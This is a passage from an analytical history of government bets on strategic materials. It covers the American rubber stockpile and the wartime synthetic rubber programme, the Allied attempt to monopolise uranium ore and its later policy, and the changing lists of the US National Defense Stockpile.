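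American officials had foreseen that a war could cut off the country's rubber supply. In 1930 the army sent Major Dwight Eisenhower, the future president, to study domestic sources of rubber, and he reported that a war which cut the sea routes to Southeast Asia would quickly leave the country short of it. In January 1940, the year after Congress passed a law on stockpiling, the Army and Navy Munitions Board put rubber on its list of fourteen strategic materials. In June 1941 the Office of Production Management, which oversaw rearmament, set a stockpile target of 1.2 million long tons, but the country reached little more than half of that.

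Field puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, a Texan businessman who controlled the government's main lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, and from 1940 was also secretary of commerce. Jones had made his name by rescuing banks in the Depression at a profit to the Treasury, and he applied the same standards to rubber. His buyers would not pay more than 18.5 cents a pound. When the navy wanted ships to unload in San Francisco so that they could return to Asia sooner, he refused to pay for rail transport to the eastern factories. After a fire in Massachusetts destroyed more than 15,000 long tons of rubber in October 1941, he reportedly said it was a good thing the rubber was insured. He doubted that Japan would cut off the supply, and he expected Latin America to make up the difference if it did.

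Jones later explained that if he had offered a few cents more, growers would have held back their rubber in the hope of still higher prices. Field answers that Jones had a strong threat to use against the cartel, which feared that the United States would build synthetic rubber plants. Planners were also wrong about Latin America, where they had predicted 120,000 tons of wild rubber in 1944 and got 32,800.

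This account is convincing for 1940 and 1941 but explains less about the 1930s. The country held 379,000 long tons of rubber at the end of 1932 and only 125,800 in 1939. Rubber was very cheap in the worst years of the Depression, but neither Congress nor the army bought a reserve. Tyre makers had no reason to store years of supply for a war because of the externality Ding and Dafoe describe. Before 1939, no official had both the duty and the money to build a stockpile.

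### Guayule and synthetic rubber

A stockpile was one of three ways to prepare. Another was to grow guayule, a desert shrub of Mexico and the American Southwest that contains usable rubber. In 1910 wild guayule provided 19 percent of the rubber in American manufactured goods, but revolution in Mexico disrupted the business, and its owners began growing the shrub in the United States. Eisenhower proposed that the government subsidise 400,000 acres of guayule, enough for about 71,400 long tons of rubber a year. The army did nothing with his report, and commercial interest disappeared when rubber prices collapsed.

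The guayule shrub takes four years to mature. Field estimates that if growers had planted 100,000 acres a year from 1935, the harvests could have replaced about 428,400 long tons of synthetic rubber, a third of wartime output. He does not estimate the plan's cost in detail, but he accepts that guayule would have cost more than imported rubber. Congress voted $45 million for guayule in March 1942, three weeks after the fall of Singapore. Farmers soon wanted their land back for more profitable crops, and they ploughed up most of the guayule before it could yield much.

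That left synthetic rubber. The main American type, GR-S, combined three parts of the gas butadiene with one part of the liquid styrene. Chemical companies already made styrene in quantity, but nobody in the United States made butadiene commercially. Standard Oil of New Jersey proposed to make it from petroleum, using a process not yet tested at full scale. The government had a similar programme ready to begin in November 1940. Jones cancelled it the following February, saying that the rubber in stock would last three years. A month later he offered money for only four small demonstration plants and none for butadiene. No work had begun on any butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

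The first one opened in April 1943. Under pressure, officials had added some plants that made butadiene from alcohol, which was easier and could use surplus grain. Up to June 1944, the alcohol plants produced three-quarters of all butadiene.

GR-S was also an imperfect substitute. It heats up more than natural rubber when it flexes, so manufacturers had to blend in natural rubber for almost every product. Some products, such as aircraft tyres, could contain no GR-S at all. Blends took longer to mill and needed up to a third more labour. In 1942, advisers told an official committee that natural rubber would make up only 10 percent of total needs. At the end of the war, the figure was about 30 percent. Germany had a more advanced synthetic rubber industry, but it never managed without natural rubber either, and even tried growing a Russian dandelion for its latex.

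### What a larger stockpile would have cost

The synthetic programme made about 3 billion pounds (1.34 million long tons) of rubber during the war. To estimate what it would have cost to buy natural rubber in advance instead, Field prices the same amount at 20 cents a pound, natural rubber's highest price before the United States entered the war.

| Extra natural rubber | Cost | Synthetic programme | Cost |
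|---|---|---|---|
| Buying 3 billion pounds | $600 million | Building 51 plants | $700 million |
| Moving it in and out of warehouses | $160 million | Running them for two years at $2 million a day | $1,460 million |
| Four years' storage | $20 million | | |
| Total | $780 million | Total | $2,160 million |

The stockpile would have saved $1.38 billion, about two-thirds of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

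The conclusion does not depend much on the price. Jones was haggling over one or two cents. Such large purchases might well have pushed the price above 20 cents, but the stockpile would have remained the cheaper choice until rubber cost about 66 cents a pound.

Timing is a more serious problem. In 1941, when the country was buying fastest, imports exceeded use by about 242,000 long tons. At that pace, adding 1.34 million long tons would have taken five and a half years, so buying would have had to begin around 1936. Field is right that the growers had plenty of spare capacity, since the cartel was holding exports down, but a faster build-up would have required the cartel to raise its quotas and the navy to find more ships.

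Stored rubber keeps for three to five years, so with an early start, rubber from 1936 would have been deteriorating by the time of Pearl Harbor. The government could have sold its oldest rubber to manufacturers and replaced it. This was practical because American factories, at their 1941 rate, would have used up the enlarged stockpile of about 2 million long tons in roughly two and a half years. But each complete turnover would have added as much as $160 million in handling costs, which Field does not include.

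Field also bases the size of his stockpile on wartime output, which nobody could have known in 1939. The target that officials set is a fairer test. Buying the 566,000 long tons still needed to reach it, at 20 cents a pound, would have cost about $250 million excluding storage and replaced about 42 percent of the synthetic output. That would have been cheap protection, but by June 1941 there was no longer time to import it all.

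Finally, the government would have paid for the stockpile whether or not war came, whereas it paid for most of the synthetic programme only after the cutoff. On Field's totals, buying in advance was worthwhile if the chance of losing Southeast Asia was above about 36 percent, and many officials in 1940 thought it was higher. That figure leaves out the resale value of unused rubber and the damage a shortage does, which both favour the stockpile, and interest, which counts against it. The comparison also gives the plants no value after the war, though they became the basis of a profitable industry. Even so, the gap between the two totals is wide enough that fairly large corrections would not close it, and Field's case for a much bigger stockpile is strong. His claim that it could have replaced the whole synthetic programme is weaker, because the government would have had to start buying in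 the mid-1930s and correctly guess how long the war would last.

### How well the synthetic programme did

Popular accounts often call the synthetic rubber programme a miracle, and the American Chemical Society published an admiring history of it in 1998. In November 1945 the government's director of rubber programmes said that, broadly, no vehicle had sat idle for lack of tyres and rubber shortages had not delayed any military operation.

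Field disputes this, noting that in 1944 the army stripped tyres from vehicles at home to send to Europe and accepted new vehicles without spares, some without any tyres. He also argues that the shortage helped to rule out an invasion of France in 1943. He estimates that an invasion would have needed about 222,000 long tons of rubber, the extra amount the country used in 1944, and that emptying the 1943 stockpile would still have left a gap of about 83,000. This estimate is rough because use also rose in 1944 as more synthetic rubber became available. Field also lists the shortage of landing craft as an obstacle.

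The programme's admirers are right about the period after the spring of 1942, when the country had no other way to get enough rubber and engineers built a large industry in about two years. Field mostly criticises the lost year before Pearl Harbor and the preference for petroleum. Even though the plants worked, the government had prepared badly, because it had to build 51 of them in the middle of a war while limiting drivers to 35 miles an hour to save their tyres.

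### Rubber since 1945

Synthetic rubber kept most of its new market after the war. In the United States, natural rubber recovered to only about 40 percent of use. Worldwide, synthetic overtook natural in the early 1960s and reached about 70 percent in the 1970s. Its share has since fallen to a little over half, partly because radial tyres, now standard on cars, need more natural rubber than older designs did. Natural rubber production still grew, and is now about 14 million tonnes a year, more than twenty times what it was in 1927.

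When the Korean War began in 1950, the American government rushed to buy natural rubber, even though it owned a large synthetic rubber industry. A Senate subcommittee under Lyndon Johnson urged the country to stockpile rubber "as if our very lives depended upon it". By the mid-1950s the reserve held more than a million tons. Officials then decided this was too much. They began selling the rubber in 1959, despite protests from Malayan growers, and nearly all of it had been disposed of by the early 2000s.

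Heavy truck and aircraft tyres still depend on natural rubber because of the heat they build up. In 2024 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, warned the Department of Homeland Security that China could now cut off the Southeast Asian supply, and advised the department to consider a new national stockpile. The blight that ruined Ford's plantations could also spread to Southeast Asia, since almost all the rubber trees there are, as Field notes, genetically identical to wild ones in Brazil.

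The European Union put natural rubber on its list of critical raw materials in 2017, when Europe depended on imports from Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Chemistry World's *New classification sees nine materials pass threshold of supply risk*. The tyre makers' association, ETRMA, welcomed the listing's renewal in *EU lists natural rubber as a critical raw material* (2020), saying that tyres used about 76 percent of the world's natural rubber and that no substitute could replace it in every use. The EU dropped rubber from the list in 2023 because its supply-risk score had fallen below the threshold. Grohol and Veeh (2023), in *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023*, explain that the score fell mainly because the estimated share of recycled material rose from 1 to 5 percent and analysts became slightly more optimistic about substitutes.

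Neither change made Europe noticeably safer. It still imports all its natural rubber, and Grohol and Veeh acknowledge that the method does not account for a cartel among producing countries. Rubber has had two such cartels, and the first drove the price above a dollar a pound.

### Scoring the rubber bets

The Stevenson plan was a bet on leverage, and the American measures were bets on insurance.

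| Bet | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | Years it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Stevenson plan | Passed | Failed: Dutch output more than doubled | Passed at first, then failed | 1922 to about 1925 |
| American stockpile before the war | Passed | Passed | Partly passed: too small, but it lasted until synthetic arrived | 1942 to 1944 |
| American guayule project | Passed | Passed | Failed: little rubber before the war ended | Never |
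| American synthetic programme | Passed | Passed | Partly passed: late, and still dependent on natural rubber | From 1943 |
| American stockpile after the war | Passed | Weakened as synthetic spread | Unclear: no cutoff came | 1950s |

British officials were right that the world would want more rubber, but they misjudged how quickly other growers would respond to a high price, even though their own committee had warned them about the Dutch before the plan began. Britain's leverage lasted about three years, compared with 110 years for the Bengal saltpeter monopoly, because its main competitor had already planted rubber trees.

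The American record is harder to classify. The government correctly forecast that rubber would be strategic, putting it on its strategic list almost two years before Pearl Harbor. But it then bought too little rubber, partly because the official in charge of the money was waiting for a lower price.

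## Uranium and the attempt to control the world's ore, 1943 to 2026

Unlike rubber, which was already a large industry when governments began to compete for it, uranium had few uses before 1939 beyond colouring glass and pottery. Then physicists learned that its atoms could split and release energy, and within five years the United States and Britain were secretly buying as much of it as they could. They were betting that the ore was rare enough for one alliance to own nearly all of it. After the war, governments also bet that uranium would run short, and spent heavily on finding more and on ways to use less.

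Turning ore into an explosive is a further, much harder step. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A state can raise the share of uranium-235 (enrichment). Alternatively, it can put natural uranium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 becomes plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically (reprocessing). *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the United States needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for each uranium-235 bomb, and about 500 tonnes for its plutonium programme, which made several bombs.

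### Buying up the ore

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted ore for his own plants and wanted to keep it from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. *Combined Development Trust* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) recounts that he began with a secret survey, whose staff went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy ore and mining rights. The Manhattan Project hid the spending from Congress by moving tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account.

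The Trust's most valuable source was Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo with the world's richest uranium ore. Belgium gave the Trust exclusive rights to the mine's output. Brazil and the Netherlands agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. Thorium can be turned into a nuclear explosive, but only with the help of uranium. By the start of 1947 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium, 68 percent of it from the Congo, according to *Manhattan Project feed materials program*.

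Groves also used force. Soviet troops were going to reach a German uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, before the Americans could, so in March 1945 he arranged for 612 bombers to destroy it. The air force bombed a German army headquarters at the same time to disguise the purpose of the raid (Houghton 2013, *The Principal Uncertainty*). The next month an Allied team removed a large stock of Belgian ore from a salt mine at Stassfurt, which would soon be in the Soviet zone.

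### Groves's letter of December 1945

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported the Trust's findings to Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, on 3 December. Eight of his ten numbered points can be compared with what happened later.

| Groves's point | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. The Trust's countries control 97% of output from countries now producing uranium | Probably about right, but only for a year or two |
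| 2. Of large lower-grade deposits that could soon be worked commercially, South Africa has 60% and Sweden 40% | South Africa became a major producer in the 1950s; Sweden mined very little |
| 3. Of large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more if cost is ignored, the United States and India have 35%, Russia and Argentina 65% | By 1960 the United States was the leading Western producer; India and Argentina stayed small |
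| 4. Only Russia, and possibly Sweden, could soon challenge the Trust, and Russian ore is "far inferior" | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
| 5. China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa (Angola) may have undiscovered ore but lack the industry to use it | China tested a bomb in 1964; the largest new finds were elsewhere, including Australia, Niger and Kazakhstan |
| 6. The Trust's countries control about 65% of thorium | Thorium never became an important weapons material |
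| 7. An atomic project needs a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium | Reasonable for a plutonium programme, but the Soviet Union captured roughly that much in Germany in 1945 |
| 8. Complete control of the world's ore is impossible | Correct |

He also said that the figures were rough and that the government should keep them secret, even from Americans "who might be tempted to profit by the information".

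Groves put the Trust's share lower for poorer ore: 97 percent of existing production, 60 percent of deposits that companies could soon work, and 35 percent of large deposits that only a buyer indifferent to cost would use. The monopoly was therefore strong only against buyers who cared about price, and a state building a bomb had little reason to. Ord reports that separating uranium-235 took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, so a government that had already accepted that expense could pay several times the normal price for ore.

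Groves wrote that Russia probably could not use its deposits "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He thought this unlikely, but Stalin did disregard the costs.

### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

Groves was right that the Soviet Union started with very little. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviets had no significant uranium mining and had found no promising deposits, according to Physics Today. The deposits their geologists later found in Central Asia were so remote that building roads and mines took years.

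Soviet teams therefore took uranium from the countries their army had occupied. In 1945 they found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Ord notes that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, thought captured uranium had brought forward the start of the first plutonium reactor by about a year. The Soviet Union also had access to the old mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, whose ore the Curies had used.

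The biggest source was just across the border in Saxony. According to the Historical Association, nobody knew in August 1945 that the Saxon side of these mountains held Europe's richest uranium deposits, and Jáchymov's reputation had drawn attention away from them. Wismut, the company that now cleans up the Saxon mines, dates the start of the Soviet search to 14 September 1945, eleven weeks before Groves wrote his letter, which did not mention Germany. The mines produced only 17.2 tonnes in 1946, but they supplied uranium for the Soviet bomb tested in August 1949 and employed about 200,000 people by 1950–51. By 1990 East Germany had produced more than 200,000 tonnes, over twenty times what the Manhattan Project had acquired.

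Gordin concludes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage of ore significantly hampered the Soviet project. If a captured stock of about 100 tonnes saved the project a year, then the Trust's purchases and the removal of the Stassfurt ore may well have delayed it by a year or two, far less than Groves was expecting.

### How much of the twenty years was ore?

In May 1945 two presidential science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three to four years. Groves thought twenty years was much more likely, according to a 1972 study for the U.S. Congress. But his estimates varied, and Gordin quotes him giving seven to ten years at a peacetime pace in September, five to twenty in October, and fifteen to twenty in November, four days before the letter.

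He gave mostly industrial reasons. Groves consulted the companies that had built his plants (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). A DuPont official told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had "allowed machinery to pound itself to death". On 1 June the president of DuPont told a government committee that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant like the American one, even if it had the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive estimated at least ten years for an enrichment plant, including five to develop the fine barriers that separate the two forms of uranium.

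None of these figures reaches twenty years, and Groves may have added time because he knew about the ore and most other forecasters did not. No document shows how much of his estimate was based on ore and how much on industry. But in 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints in 1945, and he attributed this to the size of the industrial effort. Industry probably accounted for most of the estimate, and the ore monopoly made him more confident in it.

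Both assumptions failed for much the same reason. Gordin points out that Groves identified the obstacles that slowed the Soviet programme most, including the uranium shortage and ruined heavy industry. But Groves underestimated how far Stalin could force a poor and exhausted country to overcome them. He also seems to have left Soviet spying out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than anyone else making them. One Soviet agent, Donald Maclean, worked at the British embassy in Washington and passed on information about the Trust.

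Other official forecasts were also too long. In September 1948 the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet test was mid-1953.

### Ore as the keystone of international control

American officials also hoped to use the scarcity of ore to prevent an arms race. Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a board of consultants to design a system of international control. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist.

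In Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants reasoned that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, because it was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. They also reasoned that an international agency would have a limited area to survey, because rich ore occurred only under special geological conditions. They proposed that the agency own or lease every useful deposit and do all the mining. Inspectors would then not have to work out whether a country's mine served a power station or a bomb, because any mine outside the agency would be illegal.

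The consultants knew prospectors would find more uranium and wanted an arrangement that would stay valid "for the next decade or two" and could change afterwards. Besides controlling ore, the agency would run the enrichment plants and the large reactors, which the consultants considered the most dangerous operations. Some smaller reactors could remain in national hands, because the consultants believed fuel could be "denatured", or contaminated so that it was hard to use in a bomb. The 1972 congressional study noted that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in the twenty-five years since.

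Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he called tight control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan", but he proposed giving the agency "dominion" over ore, a vaguer word than ownership. He also added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

He had changed the wording because people on his own side objected. Fred Searls, the mining engineer on his team, doubted that an agency could manage all the world's sources. A mining executive warned that international management would upset wages and cause friction between nationalities. John Hancock, another member of the team, argued that countries would refuse to surrender mines where uranium was a by-product of something more valuable. South Africa was soon such a case, because it extracted its uranium from gold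 ore.

Countries with uranium had a different complaint. In *Cablegram from Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), the delegation accepted that international control of ore was essential but objected that countries would have to hand over their raw materials first. In return, the United States would promise to share its knowledge, factories and weapons at some indefinite time, if Congress agreed. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected international ownership altogether as interference in the internal affairs of states. In December 1946 the UN commission approved a report that no longer required the agency to own mines, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the talks deadlocked and ended in 1949.

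Geology did not cause this failure. In April 1946, Oppenheimer told Baruch's team that he thought the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet one, according to Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Even if every government had signed, the agency would have faced many more mines than its designers expected, in countries they had not considered. The consultants had hoped their forecast would hold for at least a decade, and it was out of date within about that time.

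### How control moved to enrichment and reprocessing

*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that by the 1950s uranium was too abundant for anyone to control at the mine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, therefore took on a narrower role than the agency proposed in 1946. The IAEA does not own or run uranium mines. Under the standard agreements that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, its full accounting and inspection begin only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Later rules added some reporting on mines.

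The world now mines roughly 60,000 tonnes of uranium a year. At Ord's figure of 10 tonnes a bomb, an inspector at the mines would have to notice the loss of one part in 6,000. Enrichment plants are much easier to watch because only about a dozen countries have them, and most of the work of making a uranium bomb takes place there. Enriching natural uranium to the 4 percent uranium-235 of ordinary reactor fuel takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach the 90 percent typical of weapons. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel and an enrichment plant is therefore much closer to a bomb than one with a large mine.

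Reprocessing can also supply material for a weapon, because it separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and a state can use that plutonium without any enrichment. Before separation, the plutonium is hard to steal or handle because the used fuel is so radioactive. In the late 1970s the main exporting countries agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Governments can still control uranium at the enrichment stage, but less effectively than they once could. The enrichment plants of the 1940s were among the largest industrial projects ever built. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States developed practical centrifuges, which Ord estimates are about 50 times as efficient as other methods. A centrifuge plant uses little power and can fit inside an ordinary-looking building. Pakistan built one with designs stolen from a European company,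 and Iran hid one for years. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, it attacked two enrichment sites and a complex that included a plant for preparing uranium for enrichment.

Uranium is still essential for nuclear weapons, as the consultants predicted, but the step at which outsiders can control it has changed. AI rules tied to computing power also have to allow for the possibility of such a change.

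### The uranium boom and the glut

While some officials were trying to monopolise uranium, others feared that the Allies did not have enough. In 1946 Lord Portal, who oversaw Britain's atomic production, told Commonwealth leaders that earlier estimates of supply had been optimistic, according to the *Minutes of Meeting of Prime Ministers*. In April 1947 President Truman asked Lilienthal, by then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether the raw materials situation had improved.

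The Commission responded by paying for discovery. In 1948 it guaranteed minimum prices for American ore and offered a $10,000 bonus for finding a rich new deposit. It later added bonuses for new mines and built access roads. Thousands of prospectors, many of them amateurs, searched with Geiger counters. By 1960 American mines were producing about 13,600 tonnes of uranium a year, 50% more than the Manhattan Project had acquired worldwide. Time reported that Congress's atomic energy committee had concluded that there was plenty of ore in sight and that, given several years' notice, the military could have as many bombs as it thought necessary.

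This insurance worked, because the United States no longer needed the Congo's ore when the country became independent in 1960 and its Belgian mining company closed Shinkolobwe. But the Commission had already bought too much. In 1957 it announced that it no longer wanted production to grow, and in 1958 it limited its purchases to ore from reserves that companies had already developed. In 1959 it declined to extend its Canadian contracts, and the Ontario mining town of Elliot Lake lost most of its population. The Commission stretched out its American contracts to keep mines open and did not stop buying until the end of 1970.

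From the mid-1960s the government also refused to enrich foreign uranium for use in American reactors, to protect domestic miners from the surplus it had paid them to create. Twenty years earlier it had been buying foreign ore to keep it from rivals.

### Reactor forecasts and breeders

Fears of a uranium shortage returned in the early 1970s, this time because of expected growth in nuclear power. In 1974 the IAEA forecast that the world would have about 4,450 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was about 350. The Atomic Energy Commission expected roughly 1,000 gigawatts in the United States alone, which had fewer than 100 in 2000.

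Forecasters had assumed that demand for electricity would keep growing as it had since the war. American use had been rising by about 7 percent a year, a rate that would have increased it sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Reactors also took longer to build and cost more than planners expected, and power companies cancelled orders for more than a hundred reactors in the United States.

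For a few years, the market seemed to confirm the forecasts. The price of uranium rose from about $6 a pound in 1973 to about $43 in 1978, partly because producers in Canada, Australia, France and South Africa had formed a cartel in 1972 with their governments' help. The Atomic Energy Commission also contributed to the increase. In 1973 it began to require power companies to reserve enrichment services years in advance, so they bought uranium for reactors that they never finished.

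Several governments responded with breeder reactors. An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy from the scarce uranium-235. A breeder turns uranium-238 into plutonium faster than it uses up its fuel, so in principle it can get dozens of times more energy from each tonne of ore. President Nixon made a demonstration breeder a national goal in 1971, and France, West Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own programmes.

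Breeders cost more to build than ordinary reactors, so they were worthwhile only if uranium became very expensive. A hypothetical example in late-1970s prices shows how expensive. An ordinary one-gigawatt reactor needs roughly 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, or 520,000 pounds of uranium oxide, the form in which it is traded. At $40 a pound, that costs $21 million. If a breeder eliminated this bill but cost $500 million more to build, with annual financing charges of 10 percent, its owner would pay an extra $50 million a year to save $21 million. The breeder would break even only if uranium reached about $96 a pound, more than twice the 1978 peak. This example leaves out the breeder's savings on enrichment and the cost of reprocessing, which is expensive.

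Uranium became cheaper instead. In 1983 Congress cancelled the American demonstration breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee, after spending more than $1.5 billion on it. West Germany finished its breeder at Kalkar in 1985 but never fuelled it, and sold the site, which became an amusement park. France closed Superphénix, the largest breeder ever built, after about a decade of frequent shutdowns. Japan's Monju reactor started up in 1994, leaked sodium coolant the next year and hardly ran again. Russia still operates two large breeders, and China and India have built their own, so the technology can work. The uranium shortage that was expected to make it profitable has not happened.

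### Russian fuel and the return of concern

By the end of 2000 uranium cost about $7 a pound, partly because of a source that no forecaster of the 1970s had counted. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. This fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity for two decades. The price of uranium passed $130 in 2007, after a flood at a large Canadian mine, fell below $20 in 2016, and rose above $100 early in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, the 2024 peak was about half the 1978 peak.

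The cheap Russian fuel also helped put American enrichment plants out of business. The last of the government-built plants closed in 2013, which left one commercial plant in the country, owned by a European company. Russia mines only about 5 percent of the world's uranium but has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was supplying about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactors used.

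Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers available until the end of 2027 for power companies that have no other source. Russia announced its own restrictions on sales to the United States that November. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment in the United States.

A shortage of enrichment also affects the demand for ore, because each can partly replace the other. The natural uranium needed for a kilogram of fuel depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste:

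natural uranium (kg) = (fuel % − waste %) ÷ (0.711 − waste %)

To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent uranium-235, a plant that leaves 0.3 percent in the waste needs 9.0 kilograms of natural uranium. If it leaves 0.2 percent, it needs 7.4 kilograms but must do about 24 percent more enrichment work. Plants with spare capacity can therefore use less ore than plants without it.

In November 2025 the United States put uranium back on its official list of critical minerals. It had dropped uranium in 2022 because the Energy Act of 2020 excludes fuels. There is some reason to worry about ore. Kazakhstan produces about two-fifths of the world's uranium and sends part of it to market through Russia, and in 2025 Niger's military government nationalised a large French-run mine. But most American imports come from Canada and Australia, both close allies, and Kazakhstan. The more serious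 American weakness is in enrichment, which a list of minerals does not cover.

### Scoring the uranium bets

The Baruch Plan is not in the table because no state ever committed itself to it.

| Bet | Need test | Scarcity test | Control test | Years it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Development Trust | Passed | Failed: new deposits in Saxony and elsewhere | Partly passed: slowed the Soviet bomb by perhaps a year or two | 1944 to about 1948 |
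| American purchase programme | Passed | Failed by 1957 | Passed: secure domestic supply, at the cost of a glut | 1948 to about 1957 |
| Breeder reactors | Passed, though far below forecast | Failed: uranium stayed cheap enough | Failed: most programmes closed | Never |
| Controls on enrichment and reprocessing | Passed | Partly passed: still few plants, but centrifuges spread | Partly passed: nine states have nuclear weapons | 1970s to the present |
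| American return to enrichment | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | From 2024 |

The Trust's ore monopoly lasted about four years, slightly longer than the roughly three years of leverage Britain got from the Stevenson rubber plan. Groves lost his monopoly to deposits that nobody had looked for properly, because hardly anyone had wanted uranium until 1939. His figure of 97 percent described the mines of 1945 fairly well but was poor evidence of how much uranium the world contained.

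## The American stockpile and the lists of critical materials, 1939 to 2026

The bets described so far each concerned a single material, but the United States has also bet on dozens at once through the National Defense Stockpile, a government reserve of raw materials for wartime. Officials have been revising its contents and goals for almost ninety years, and their lists show how well governments choose which materials to worry about.

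### The list of 1940

American experts were listing materials that the country might lack in a war long before the government bought any. Pehrson's *What Are Strategic and Critical Materials?* (1944) traces the first list to the geologist C. K. Leith, who compiled it unofficially in 1917. *Minerals at War*, a history from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that military planners named 28 minerals in 1921 and drew up six more lists over the next fifteen years, with no real effect on policy.

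In June 1939 Congress authorised $100 million for a stockpile. That August the army and navy planned to start with tin, manganese, tungsten, chromium, quinine, manila fibre, optical glass and quartz crystal, according to a State Department memorandum. The money came slowly. Early in 1940 Roosevelt wrote in *President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State* that $15 million would allow reasonable progress over the next year and that the country could hardly afford more. By Pearl Harbor, Congress had provided $70 million and buyers had spent $54 million of it, according to the National Research Council's *Stockpile History* (2008).

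In January 1940 the Army and Navy Munitions Board named fourteen "strategic" materials, which came entirely or mostly from abroad. The table compares them with the official American list of critical minerals from November 2025.

| Material | Main military use in 1940 | On the 2025 list? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimony | Hardening lead in bullets and batteries | Yes | |
| Chromium | Armour and stainless steel | Yes | |
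| Coconut shell char | Gas mask filters | No | Other sources of activated carbon |
| Manganese | Steelmaking | Yes | |
| Manila fibre | Ships' ropes | No | Nylon and other synthetic fibres |
| Mercury | Detonators | No | Other explosives, and limits on a toxic metal |
| Mica | Insulation in radios | No | Transistors and other insulators |
| Nickel | Armour and other alloys | Yes | |
| Quartz crystal | Tuning radios | No | Factory-grown crystals |
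| Quinine | Treating malaria | No | Synthetic drugs |
| Rubber | Tyres | No | Synthetic rubber, in part |
| Silk | Parachutes and powder bags | No | Nylon |
| Tin | Cans and solder | Yes | |
| Tungsten | Cutting tools and armour-piercing shells | Yes | |

Six of the fourteen are still on the list, all of them metals. American law restricts the list to minerals, so rubber could not appear even though heavy tyres still need it. The Board's record is better if we count only the nine minerals, since six of them remain after 85 years.

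The Board also named fifteen "critical" materials, which it expected to be easier to obtain. The 2025 list includes aluminium, graphite, platinum and vanadium but omits the other eleven, which were asbestos, cork, hides, iodine, kapok, opium, optical glass, phenol, tanning materials, toluol and wool.

Substitution explains most of the departures, but the stockpile was slow to reflect it. Time's *Stockpile Follies* reports that in the early 1990s the stockpile held 150,000 tons of tannin, once used for cavalry saddles, 22 million pounds of mica and 3.3 million ounces of quinine. Quinine was still needed in 1966, when the government released some of its stock for troops in Vietnam because a strain of malaria there resisted the synthetic drug that had replaced it.

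### Planning for a war that kept changing

After the Second World War, Congress made the stockpile permanent. Officials set the goal for each material by estimating how much the country would need in an imagined war and subtracting what it could still produce or import. The goals therefore depended on forecasts about both materials and war. The dollar amounts below are not adjusted for inflation and come from the National Research Council, its companion chapter *Historical Context* (2008), and CSIS.

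| Year | War assumed | Goal | Holdings | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950, before Korea | Five years, conventional | $4.0 billion | $1.6 billion | |
| 1952 | Five years, conventional | $7.5 billion | $4.0 billion | |
| 1958 | Three years | | | 63 of 75 materials |
| 1962 | Three years | About $4.3 billion | $7.7 billion | 44% by value |
| 1989 | Three years, worldwide, with only Canada and Mexico as reliable suppliers | $20.6 billion | $9.6 billion | 16% by value |
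| 1992 | Under review after the Cold War | $3.3 billion | $7.1 billion | At least 54% by value |
| 1997 | One year, two overlapping regional wars | Near zero by 2003 | | Over 99% |

Within six months of North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950, Congress voted $2.9 billion for stockpiling. This was a bad time to buy, because manufacturers and other governments were also rushing to secure supplies. Washington also paid American companies to open mines and smelters. By 1959 it had spent $1.4 billion on the output of these projects, which was worth $0.8 billion at market prices.

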